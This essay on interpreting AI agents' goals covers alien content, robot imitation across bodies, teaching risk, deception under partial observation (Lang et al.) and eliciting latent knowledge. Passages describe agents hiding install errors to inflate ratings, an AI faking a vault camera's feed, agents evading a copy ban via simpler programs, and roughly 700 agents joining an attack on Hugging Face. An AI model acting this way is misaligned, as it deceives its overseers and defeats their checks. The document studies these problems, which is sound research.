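Chalmers's log would be little use if the agent's goals had not even a partial human equivalent. Davidson thought there was something incoherent in the idea of such foreign thoughts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another, so a completely alien scheme would be a language with no significant part that we could translate. But speech requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and it seems unlikely that we could attribute these to a speaker without translating the speaker's words. Evidence that we couldn't translate some activity at all would then also be evidence that it wasn't speech.

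Davidson admitted that this argument is too quick as it stands, because it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language. He therefore considered a possible counterexample in which we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He replied that we would have to know that the Saturnian was translating, and would begin to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly. He also argued that we have no grasp of what it would be for a language to be true but untranslatable.

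Partial failures are more plausible, but charity makes them hard to identify. Suppose the controller treats a harmless mould as contamination. It might share our concept of contamination and be wrong about the mould, or it might have a slightly different concept and be right. Davidson's argument implies that an interpreter can't always tell which is the case, because any disagreement makes sense only against a background of agreement.

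If Davidson is right, humans could state at least some of the beliefs and desires of any agent that had a rich set of them. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the greenhouse controller doesn't speak, so an argument about speech may not apply to it, and because an agent that nobody can interpret could still poison people. Nagel's essay also contains a reply, although it is about experience. He points out that Martians who couldn't form our concepts would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be us. The limits of human interpreters seem no better a guide to what other agents can think.

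Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, defend the possibility that Davidson rejects. They call content alien if humans do not or cannot express it. In their example, an AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else to find out why average lifespans are falling in a community. It settles on a factor it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a parasite, or it might fit none of our categories, in which case we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

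Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why radical translation might fail with such a system. We might recognise that it was sorting things intelligently but have no category that matched its sorting. More importantly, radical translation might not apply at all. Depending on the version, it requires its subject to have beliefs and desires, to act rationally or to know things, and AI systems may do none of these. Cappelen and Dever call their discussion exploratory, and the lifespan case is imaginary, so it makes alien content conceivable but doesn't show that any existing system has it.

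In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund accepts that alien languages are possible but thinks examples like this one are not very alien. The AI is still applying a predicate to objects, as people do when they call a tomato ripe. Eklund compares such predicates to Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. He reserves "alien" for differences of structure. A language might have sentences that contain nothing like names or predicates, or it might describe the world without using sentences that could be true or false.

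Such differences are hard to detect from the surface. A language in which "Socrates Plato" is a complete sentence looks strange, but if the sentence only means that Socrates is Plato, it is easy to translate. Eklund also considers an AI that writes ordinary English sentences whose underlying structure is quite unlike ours, though he stresses that this idea is speculative and faces many problems.

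Structure is the right test for a philosopher who wants to know what languages are possible, but not for the greenhouse owners. Suppose a tomato is "cleen" if it was grown before the new valve arrived and is free of residue, or if it was grown afterwards and is full of residue. A controller that wanted cleen tomatoes would behave perfectly for two years and then start poisoning people. Its goal has a familiar structure and can be stated in one English sentence. So a goal that people can state may still be dangerous, and they may never think to look for it.

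### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with content that has no translation. One is bridging, which means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien content closely enough to be useful. The two may resemble each other, or one may contain part of the other. For instance, a description of a painting conveys only some of what the painting represents.

In harder cases, interpreters would look for a human content that plays the same role as the agent's. "Ouch" expresses pain without reporting anything, so "I am in pain" isn't strictly a translation, but a listener who treats one as the other will understand most of what is going on. To match an AI system's contents with human ones in this way, people would need an account of what contents are for that doesn't depend on human life. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI economic adviser whose outputs stand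 for probability distributions over strategies in certain games. People could have reason to treat those distributions as its contents if doing so made sense of its success at guiding the economy, the task they designed it for.

Integration means acquiring the alien concept. When the AI sorts things in a new way, people could introduce a word for it, say "gloobish". Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. Deference to the AI would explain how the word got its meaning but would not be part of that meaning. People already use words this way when they rely on doctors to settle what "arthritis" refers to. It would be easy to stipulate instead that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes", but that would give people no more understanding than pointing at the light.

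It isn't clear that people can defer to a machine as they defer to a doctor. Deference may require them to respect the machine or credit it with knowledge, and neither may be appropriate for a machine. People could also learn a machine's concepts from examples, and researchers have tried teaching strong chess players concepts from a chess-playing machine. Even if the owners mastered "gloobish", they would still have to find out whether gloobish tomatoes are safe to eat.

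Cappelen and Dever end the paper by applying this to existential risk, using Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, by inaction, allow one to come to harm. Nobody could give exactly this law to a system that had no concept of injury or harm. They conclude that settling whether an AI has alien content is "a requirement on even thinking about the alignment issue". This goes too far, because although the requirement holds when owners give an agent the law as an instruction, they can also use the law to judge what the agent does, and for that only the owners need to understand harm.

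More usefully, they suggest that if the AI has no concept of harm, people could look for an alien concept suitably related to it, by checking whether facts about human flourishing help determine what the alien concept means. Suppose one number in the greenhouse controller got its role from training on reports of which customers fell ill. That number would be a better candidate than the 90th number, which tracks light reflected from stressed plants and would mean the same if nobody ate the fruit.

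### Does charity put the goals there?

A sceptic could object that charity makes interpretation circular. If interpreters must treat an agent as mostly right by their own standards, they will find human goals in it because they read those goals into it. The owners did this when they interpreted controller B.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give a similar example about a bank. A programmer trains a system to predict which borrowers will default, then retrains it to avoid costly defaults, and finally lets it learn from the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise, and the chief executive asks what the system looks for in an application. A human adviser who answered "loans that will improve the bank's health" would be dodging the question, because the bank's health is the reason for looking for some property, and the executive wants to know which property it is.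 An interpreter who confuses the reason with the property attributes the designers' purpose to the system.

They also discuss Timothy Williamson's version of charity, which is less open to the objection. In one example, Alex believes he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and decides that she has three traits, but she has none of them. By chance, Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, has all three. If the best interpretation were the one that gave Alex the most true beliefs, his word "she" would refer to Ceres, which is absurd. Williamson's principle is to maximise knowledge instead. "She" then refers to Bea, because Alex can see that she is in front of him and so knows something about her, whereas he has no contact with Ceres.

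In the greenhouse example, the principle stops interpreters from being too generous in attributing goals. Suppose controller B's record fits a concern for clean fruit, but nothing in the controller carries information about residue. An interpreter who maximised agreement with the owners might credit it with that concern, but one who maximised knowledge would have no grounds to do so, because the controller cannot know which fruit is clean.

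Internal facts narrow the possible explanations further, and can separate the sign-reversed ones that Armstrong and Mindermann proved can't be told apart by behaviour alone. Suppose a controller stores a score for each possible harvest, and a separate part of it chooses actions. An engineer who can read the scores can tell whether the controller rates clean fruit highly and picks the highest score, or rates contaminated fruit highly and picks the lowest. If the engineer later replaces the part that chooses with a standard one that picks the highest score, a controller of the first kind will behave as before, but one of the second kind will start to poison people.

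Reading the scores still doesn't settle what the second design wanted before the change. Chalmers thinks that doing what one believes will bring about what one desires is plausibly part of having beliefs and desires. By that standard, the controller wanted clean fruit, and its scores were penalties. Someone else might call the scores rewards that the controller perversely avoided. The engineer can predict what both designs will do, before and after the repair, without choosing between these descriptions.

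Looking inside an agent can't settle everything either. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for content in a network's computations to looking for a banknote's value in its molecules. A banknote is valuable because of how people use it, and Cappelen and Dever think a state's content likewise depends on its relations to the outside world. Chalmers allows for this by letting his interpreter use facts about the environment. The reply to the sceptic is therefore strongest when the interpreter combines evidence about an agent's behaviour, mechanism and surroundings, and weakest for agents that people can only watch.

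### Agents with nothing to interpret

The opposite mistake is to find goals where there are none. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, the owner replies that rocks get their meanings differently, from where their quartz crystals lie. Anyone who proposes an unfamiliar source of meaning has to explain how it could produce meaning, and the position of crystals can't. Eklund adds that the appearance of content in AI systems can be explained without assuming they have any, because people find it convenient to treat them as if they did.

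Suppose the greenhouse controller is only a table that lists a valve and lamp setting for every possible series of readings. No entry is a target, and nothing in the table compares how things are with how they should be. The controller might still have goals by Dennett's test, if we could predict its behavior by assuming it had them. But someone who requires an internal state that plays the role of a goal, like the thermostat's target, would find none.

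"Aligned" could still mean that the table's effects meet the owners' standard. It could also mean that the table serves the purpose its makers or users have for it, as an accurate clock does. Cappelen and Dever allow for something like this when they suggest interpreting AI systems through their relations to us, as tools that serve our desires. If such a controller poisoned someone, it would be faulty, but calling it disloyal would make no sense.

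The owners would lose one of the main benefits of knowing an agent's goals, which is being able to predict what it will do in new situations. Someone who knows that a gardener wants clean fruit can predict fairly well what she will do with a disinfectant valve she has never seen. With the table, the owners would have to check its entries for the new valve or test them. The table could also be dangerous even though it has no desires. A programmer could fill it in by copying the poisoner's response to every possible series of readings, and its tomatoes would be as dangerous as the poisoner's.

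## Actions that have no human counterpart

A lookup table that copies a poisoner's actions is easy to compare with her because both control the same valves, so anyone could check each entry against what she would have done. That check isn't available when an agent acts by different means. For example, a postman and a drone may both deliver a parcel, but only the drone flies over the back gardens. If nobody can tell whether the two did the same thing, it is hard to know how rules written for postmen apply to drones.

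Researchers who build machines that learn by imitation call this the correspondence problem. *Imitation With ALICE* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2002) describes an imitator that watches a demonstrator go from a starting state through a series of subgoals. The imitator must then find actions for its own body that lead from a corresponding start through corresponding subgoals. Two agents with the same body are a special case.

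The difficulty is in defining "corresponding". *Like Me?* (Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2001) argues that whether an imitation succeeds depends on a chosen criterion, which an observer may impose or an autonomous agent may set for itself. The criterion is a measure of difference, and *Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2006) distinguishes three things it can be applied to. A state is a posture, described by the angles of an agent's joints. An action is the change from one posture to the next. An effect is a change in how the body and the world are related, such as a cup's new position.

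Even one kind of effect can be measured in several ways. Suppose a demonstrator slides a cup from the 20 cm mark on her table to the 50 cm mark, and the robot's cup starts at the 40 cm mark on its own table. The robot's cup should end at 70 cm if the robot should match the displacement, at 50 cm if it should match the final position, and at 10 cm if it should mirror her. Nehaniv later titled a paper *Nine Billion Correspondence Problems*. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) explains that the title alludes to the many adjustments an imitator might have to make.

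Postures are harder to match, because the two bodies may have different joints. Alissandrakis and colleagues use a grid of weights called a correspondence matrix. If S_i is the angle of the demonstrator's joint i, and w_ij is the weight that links it to the imitator's joint j, then the imitator's target for joint j is

target_j = Σ_i S_i × w_ij

The imitator's error is the sum of the gaps between its joint angles and these targets. In one example, a person's arms and legs control the four legs of a robot dog. In another, the person's right arm controls the dog's neck and head, and the left arm wags its tail. The same human movement therefore has two quite different "correct" imitations. The researchers wrote both matrices by hand.

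### A rook, a knight and a bishop

Chess illustrates the choice of measure. Suppose a rook moves from a1 to a4 on an empty board, and we try to do the same with three other pieces.

| Imitator | Route from a1 | Ends on a4? | Stays on the a-file? | Takes one move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | a2, a3, a4 | yes | yes | no |
| Knight | b3, c5, a4 | yes | no | no |
| Bishop | b2, a3 | no | no | no |

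The knight succeeds if only the end point matters, but not if the route matters too. Knowing what the rook's move was for might show which of these applies, whereas looking harder at the knight won't. The knight has done the job if the rook stands for a taxi, but it has achieved almost nothing if the rook stands for a snowplough, because the snow on a2 and a3 hasn't been cleared.

Alissandrakis and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on a simulated board in 2002. A queen made 3,000 random moves, and other pieces tried to reach the square where each move ended. Under the basic, greedy method, a piece made whichever move brought it closest to the target and stopped when no single move would bring it closer. The king and the rook copied the queen perfectly, but the knight reached fewer than 20% of its targets. The knight's shortest route from a1 to a4 goes through b3 and then c5, which is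 farther from a4 than b3 is, so the greedy method never finds it.

The researchers then added a mechanism called ALICE (Action Learning for Imitation via Correspondence between Embodiments). It searched the knight's history for runs of two to four jumps that happened to add up to one of the queen's moves, and stored them in a library. The knight eventually copied the queen almost perfectly. It still failed occasionally near the edge, where some stored routes would have taken it off the board, but these failures disappeared when the researchers moved the walk to the middle of a much larger board.

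The bishop gained nothing from ALICE. A bishop can never leave the colour it starts on, so it cannot reach half the board however much it learns. A difference in bodies can make a correspondence hard to find, as for the knight, or impossible, as for the bishop.

### How robots learn a correspondence

In the chess experiments, the researchers chose in advance to match displacements on the board. For robots, the effects to match are rarely so easy to list, so researchers try to learn the mapping between two bodies from examples. These examples often leave out the demonstrator's actions. A video of somebody pouring tea shows where her hand goes but not what her muscles do, and a robot couldn't use muscle commands anyway. State-only imitation therefore relies on the sequence of states.

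*Cross-domain Imitation from Observations* (Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulated four-legged "ant" that demonstrates a task to a simulated two-legged runner. One function, ψ, translates the ant's states into the runner's, and another, φ, translates them back. The method trains ψ until a second network can't distinguish translated movements from the runner's real ones. But ψ could still produce realistic running unrelated to what the ant did, so the method also requires cycle consistency, φ(ψ(s)) ≈ s, which means that translating a state there and back should return roughly the original.

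A translation can be wrong even if translating it back recovers the original. If a French dictionary swaps "hot" and "cold" in both directions, an English sentence translated into French and back will come out unchanged. Raychaudhuri and colleagues point out that a mapping between two agents could similarly match the beginning of one agent's task with the end of the other's and still pass a round-trip test. They fix this by requiring the mapping to preserve how close each state is to the end of the task. After translating a demonstration of a new task into the second agent's states, they use another model to work out which of that agent's actions lead from each state to the next.

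Researchers can also train an imitator to minimize a distance between its states and the demonstrator's. Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues (2020), in *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*, did so with simulated arms, locking some of the imitator's joints so that it couldn't bend like the demonstrator. Which imitator is better depends on how the distance is measured. In their example, an arm whose tip is exactly where the demonstrator's is would be perfect if only the tip counts, but an arm with just two links is the better imitator if the position and direction of every link count.

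When two agents' states share no units, researchers can compare the distances between each agent's own states, as representational similarity analysis (RSA) does for representations. States that are far apart for the demonstrator should correspond to states that are far apart for the imitator. But a walk to the left and its mirror image to the right contain the same distances, so this method needs extra information to tell them apart.

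Each case still requires human input. Raychaudhuri and colleagues, for example, learn ψ from practice tasks that both agents perform, so someone must first decide that the ant and the runner are doing the same task.

### What robots learn from human hands

Much recent work tries to transfer skills from people to robots, because video of people is easier to collect than robot demonstrations. The robots often run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) trained one of these models partly on 14 hours of video from people wearing cameras. They treated the person as one more robot, with the palm and two fingers serving as the gripper. Each test included something that appeared only in the human video.

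| Task | What only the human video showed | Score with robot data only | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | an unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | new kinds of object | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task comes closest to learning a norm. The robot could already put eggs in cartons. People showed it a convention for which egg goes where, and it then followed that convention with a gripper that looks nothing like a hand.

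The human video helped only because the model had already trained on a wide variety of robot data. Models with little or no such training gained nothing from the video, and the benefit grew when the earlier training included other kinds of robot. Kareer and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of human and robot data overlapped more as that training became more varied. They suggest that the model had learned to represent tasks independently of the body performing them.

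Other papers also report gains from training on human video. In *Motus2* (2026), a robot's success rate on five manipulation tasks rose from 0% to 51% after its model was first trained on human video, and to 84% after further training on robot data. *Zeva-Ego* (2026) reports that adding 10,000 hours of human video raised the score on a robot benchmark from 63.8% to 75.3%. *EgoScale* (2026) finds that error in predicting people's hand movements falls almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of video. It also claims that this error strongly predicts how well real robots perform.

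In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied transfer from human video to robots by keeping the robot data fixed and increasing the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. They described human and robot hands with the same 108 numbers, which give the position and rotation of each wrist and fingertip. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a vision-language-action model, and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a model that also predicts future video. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so the rises amount to 13 and 14 extra successes, and either one alone could be due to chance.

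Errors in predicting where the wrist would move fell by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and robot, but errors in predicting wrist rotation and fingertip position showed no consistent improvement. So the robots learned roughly where a hand should go, but not how to use their fingers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that human and robot fingers need different adjustments to keep hold of an object, and that mistakes in tracking hands on video hide small movements. The second explanation would be a problem with the data rather than the bodies. Their experiment doesn't separate the two.

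The video-predicting model also didn't need to represent people and robots alike. Its internal features for human and robot hands didn't converge as the amount of human video grew, yet it succeeded slightly more often than the other model.

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a robot can't do a task by copying a person's movements. In its example, a robot watches somebody steep a tea bag. At the easiest level, the robot has the same objects in the same places. At the second level the tea bag has moved, and at the third the robot has loose leaves instead. At the hardest level it has only matcha powder, which it has to mix in. The researchers gave four models ten demonstrations of each new task and had people judge the results on a real robot. Average success from the easiest level to the hardest was 42%, 42%, 39% and 29%.

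About two-thirds of the final drop comes from a single model, which fell from 56% to 29%, while another stayed at 33%. Each task also had only one substitution per level. The results suggest that a purpose is harder to copy than a movement, but they don't establish this for robots in general. Zhou and colleagues also changed the scene but kept the difference between human and robot bodies about the same, so they tested unfamiliar objects more than unfamiliar bodies.

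### A thousand copies

Each of these robots had a person to copy, but some actions open to software agents have no human counterpart. An agent with access to enough computers could run a thousand copies of itself, restore itself from yesterday's backup, or delete the last hour of its memory. Nobody has ever done these things, so the agent has no human performance to match, and a measure of difference has nothing to compare its actions with.

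A thousand copies of an agent can do some things much as a thousand employees would, such as writing a thousand letters in a morning, but the comparison fails when a rule relies on people being different from one another. Suppose a hospital has three pharmacists check every prescription, and each misses one dangerous dose in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same dose only one time in a thousand. Three copies of one agent might each be as accurate as a pharmacist but all miss the same doses, in which case one dangerous dose in ten would get through, a hundred times as many as with the pharmacists.

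Votes, petitions and peer review rely on independence too. A harmless act can also become harmful when many agents do it. A single objection to a planning application is fine, but if a thousand copies of an agent each send one, they could bring the planning office to a halt. Large groups of agents already act together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a July 2026 test joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

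### Effects, restrictions and new norms

If we judge agents only by their effects, we don't need a human action to compare theirs with. A hospital can require that at most one dangerous dose in a thousand gets through, whoever or whatever checks the doses. Bounded alignment can also work this way.

As with the grid agent, a list of effects leaves things out. Alissandrakis and colleagues imagine a robot painter that could copy a decorator's brush strokes or throw a bucket of paint at the wall, aiming for the same even coverage. They add that the robot shouldn't leave stains on the windows or the carpet. Few people would need to tell a decorator this, partly because painting with a brush already keeps most of the paint off the carpet. When we ask another person to do something, we rely on the usual method to prevent many side effects that we never mention. We lose that protection when an agent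 uses a new method. Judging an action by its effects also fails when people can't observe them.

Designers could instead remove the unfamiliar actions. An agent that can't copy itself and works at roughly human speed can follow many of the rules people already have. But this gives up much of the reason for using the agent. Banning an action also doesn't necessarily ban its effect. A chess knight can't move to an adjacent square in one jump, but with ALICE it learned to get there in a few. Similarly, an agent that isn't allowed to copy itself might write a simpler program that does the same work and run it a thousand times.

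The bishop's restriction to one colour is much more secure, because each move, and therefore every sequence of moves, keeps it on that colour. A restriction on an agent is reliable when designers can similarly show that no combination of permitted actions gets around it. This is easy to show in chess but much harder elsewhere, partly because an agent might persuade a person to take the forbidden action for it.

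If an action is too useful to ban, people can write new norms for it, as they did for cars and companies. Norms for a role usually start from a job that humans have done. When an action has no human counterpart, a good place to start is the purpose of an existing rule. The hospital wanted independent checks, so its new rule might count all copies of an agent as one pharmacist. The planning office might count a thousand letters from copies of one agent as one objection.

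People too can make mistakes when adapting an old rule to a new kind of action, especially when the rule served several purposes or nobody remembers why it exists. They also tend to learn from accidents what a norm should forbid. It therefore seems sensible to restrict a new kind of action at first, particularly if its harm would be hard to undo, and to replace the restriction with a norm once trials have shown what the action does.

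### What would settle the dispute

Whether a behavioural definition works for such agents depends on how far people's judgements of unfamiliar actions follow from the effects of those actions. Researchers could test this by reversing the design that Zhou and colleagues used, keeping the scene the same and varying the agent's body. Several agents would produce the same effects by different means, some of which no human could use, and the people affected would judge whether each agent had behaved acceptably.

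If people gave the same verdict whatever means the agent used, the list of effects would be sufficient for those cases. If their verdicts differed, the researchers could ask why, add the missing effects, such as noise or a loss of privacy, and try again with new agents. Some people might still object to the means when nothing else differed, and no experiment could show whether they were right. But if the list stopped growing after a few rounds, people could reasonably judge even very strange agents by their effects. If every new kind of agent added to the list, nobody could write an adequate standard for an agent before seeing how it acts.

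## Differences in what humans and agents can perceive

People can judge a strange agent by its effects only if they can observe those effects, and the agent can aim for them only if it can detect them. Either side may lack the senses it needs. The greenhouse controller might have no sensor for a certain poison, so it could contaminate the crop without any change in its readings. Or the controller might detect the poison while its owners, who see only shiny red tomatoes, approve of the harvest.

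### An agent that can't see what people value

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a learner that imitates a teacher but does not observe everything the teacher cares about. In one example, a self-driving car has only cameras and distance sensors, while the human driver it learns from thinks about the road in more abstract terms.

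The teacher's reward for a state s is a weighted sum of its features, w · φ(s), like the gardener's utility for a tomato. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where the matrix A leaves out some features or combines several into one reading. Haug and colleagues call A the learner's worldview, and they call the difference between what the two observe a worldview mismatch.

To imitate the teacher, the learner adds up each quantity it can observe during the demonstrations, counting later steps for less, and looks for a policy that gives the same totals. It can't distinguish two policies if their feature totals differ by a vector v that A turns into zero. The teaching risk, ρ, measures how much such differences could matter to the teacher:

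ρ = max w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

Haug and colleagues scale the weight vector w to length 1. The risk is therefore 0 if the learner can observe everything that affects the reward, and 1 if it can observe none of it.

Suppose the owners give a weight of 0.8 to ripeness and 0.6 to cleanness, meaning freedom from residue. These weights have length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If the controller can detect only ripeness, the hidden direction is cleanness and the teaching risk is 0.6. A gardener then demonstrates a policy that scores 10 on each feature, which is worth 14 to the owners. A controller that scores 10 on ripeness matches her on the only feature it can detect, but if it scores 0 on cleanness, its policy is worth only 8. The loss of 6 equals the teaching risk multiplied by 10, the distance between the two policies' feature scores. Any policy that matches the gardener's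 on everything the controller can detect loses at most the teaching risk multiplied by the distance between its scores and hers.

When several features are hidden, the risk depends on all their weights, not just the largest. With three features weighted 0.8, 0.48 and 0.36, hiding the last two also gives a risk of 0.6, because √(0.48² + 0.36²) = 0.6. The learner doesn't have to observe each feature separately. If the controller had a single sensor that measured the sum of ripeness and cleanness, it would miss only changes in which one rose by as much as the other fell, and the risk would fall to (0.8 − 0.6)/√2, or about 0.14. The controller would have a low risk without representing either ripeness or cleanness, which is more evidence that an agent can register what people care about without dividing up the world as they do.

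A real learner matches the teacher's totals only approximately. The main theorem covers this case:

loss < ε/σ + ρ × D

Here ε bounds the mismatch in the totals that the learner observes, and D is the greatest distance between any two policies' feature totals. σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a difference that the learner can observe. Better imitation reduces ε but not the second term, so more demonstrations can't make up for a missing sensor.

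Sometimes the teacher shouldn't demonstrate the best policy. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go straight to the right-hand end and step back and forth between the last two cells. The learner can't distinguish this policy from its mirror image, so it might go left and collect penalties. A teacher who steps back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour collects less reward, but the learner's worst simple mistake is then to step between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour, which brings much smaller penalties.

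*Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to learners with their own preferences and constraints. If a learner stays away from certain squares, it may get less reward by matching an ideal demonstration as closely as it can than by copying a more modest one.

Haug and colleagues tested their measure on a simulated 20-by-20 grid, divided into 100 blocks with random rewards. They gave learners random worldviews, with 1 to 100 readings each, and had them imitate an optimal teacher. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the theorem's limit on the loss is often well above the actual loss. When distant rewards counted for nearly as much as immediate ones, a learner could succeed by finding any good block.

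Their remedy is to teach the learner a missing feature, which for a machine could mean installing a sensor. Their algorithm repeatedly adds whichever available feature reduces the risk most. On a small grid with a few valuable blocks and a few dangerous ones, it usually started with a feature for one of those blocks. Learners did much better with features chosen this way than with random ones. Another method did slightly better, but it had to simulate the learner's training with every candidate feature, which took far longer.

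This remedy requires a teacher who knows both w and A. The greenhouse owners may not know what the controller's 200 numbers leave out, and if they have never heard that disinfectant leaves a residue, they won't think to buy a residue sensor. The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, so it doesn't fit owners who refuse to trade any safety for ripeness.

### Raters who see only part of the outcome

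The reverse mismatch arises when people rate an agent's work without seeing everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what reinforcement learning from human feedback produces in this situation. In its main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer and can add a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only a log.

Suppose the installation works half the time, and that when the log is blank, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, worth −5, and an 80% chance that it never tried, worth 0. The rater therefore values a blank log at −1.

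| What happens | True value | What the rater sees | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation works | 6 | a success message | 6 |
| It fails and the agent shows the error | −4 | an error message | −4 |
| It fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | a blank log | −1 |

An agent that shows its errors has an average true value of 1, and the rater also values it at 1. An agent that hides its errors has a true value of 0.5, but the rater values it at 2.5, so training on these ratings rewards hiding errors. To remove this incentive, the rater would have to believe that the chance of a hidden failure is above 80%.

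Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where an agent's policy makes the rater overestimate its results more, on average, than a reference policy does, and looks better to the rater as a result. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive.

Raters can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, so the rater suspects the agent did nothing. The agent can get better ratings by producing a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The agent reduces the rater's underestimation of its work but lowers the true value of the outcome. They compare it to a PhD student who could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour with her adviser on the details, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

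Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal by the partial ratings but not in truth, it must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to any policy that is optimal in truth but not by the ratings. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and that raters choose by Boltzmann rationality, given their beliefs about what they didn't see. Lang and colleagues consider the second assumption optimistic, since real raters make other mistakes too.

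Developers might correct the ratings if they knew exactly what raters believe on seeing each observation, but even then the ratings may fit several sets of values. For example, a success message looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, the ratings will be the same whether success has a value of 6 in both cases, or 2 with errors visible and 10 with errors hidden, because both average 6. An agent trained on the second set of values would hide errors on purpose. The mathematics resembles that of teaching risk, except that here the developer is the one who can't distinguish certain differences in value.

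Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated cases with an artificial rater. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though in one of them by luck. No people took part, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in practice.

Nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops formal models of this kind. Raters could also ask the agent what they missed.

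### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to get reliable answers to such questions. Its example is a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, receives images from a camera in the vault and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions with the best predicted rating.

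Some of these actions would stop a thief. Others would swap the diamond for a fake or alter the camera so that it kept showing the diamond after a thief took it. People would rate the videos of all these actions highly.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on the sensors, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them. They also think it would be dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

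But the model can't reliably predict the false image unless it takes the tampering into account, so information about the tampering must be somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this the model's latent knowledge, and Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the model to report it. "Knowledge" here can mean just information the model uses to make predictions, without conscious belief.

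An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can provide correct answers only for situations they understand, such as a weak AI's clumsy attempts at tampering, so developers would train the reporter on these and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator can locate the diamond in that representation and report its position. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that belief as its answer.

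| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on the pedestal, in plain view | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a perfect false image | no | yes | none |

Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse. If people answered 10 of 1,000 questions wrongly, a perfect human simulator would match all 1,000 answers and a perfect direct translator only 990, so training would favour the simulator.

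Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, so they don't claim that training will necessarily produce a human simulator. To make the human simulator case tractable, they assume that the predictor and the human both reason with tidy networks of variables. They also see some reason for hope, because the predictor has already inferred what happened and translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer.

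### Attempts to elicit knowledge

Experiments on this problem use facts that the researchers know but withhold from training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses no human answers. Its algorithm searches for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", in which the model can predict each label from the others. It also penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true.

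In one test, the method had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right 80% of the time, as accurate as training on the true answers, while five human annotators averaged about 60%. So a model can contain usable information that human raters could not have supplied. But the method worked only for concepts already prominent in the model. It did no better than chance when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun.

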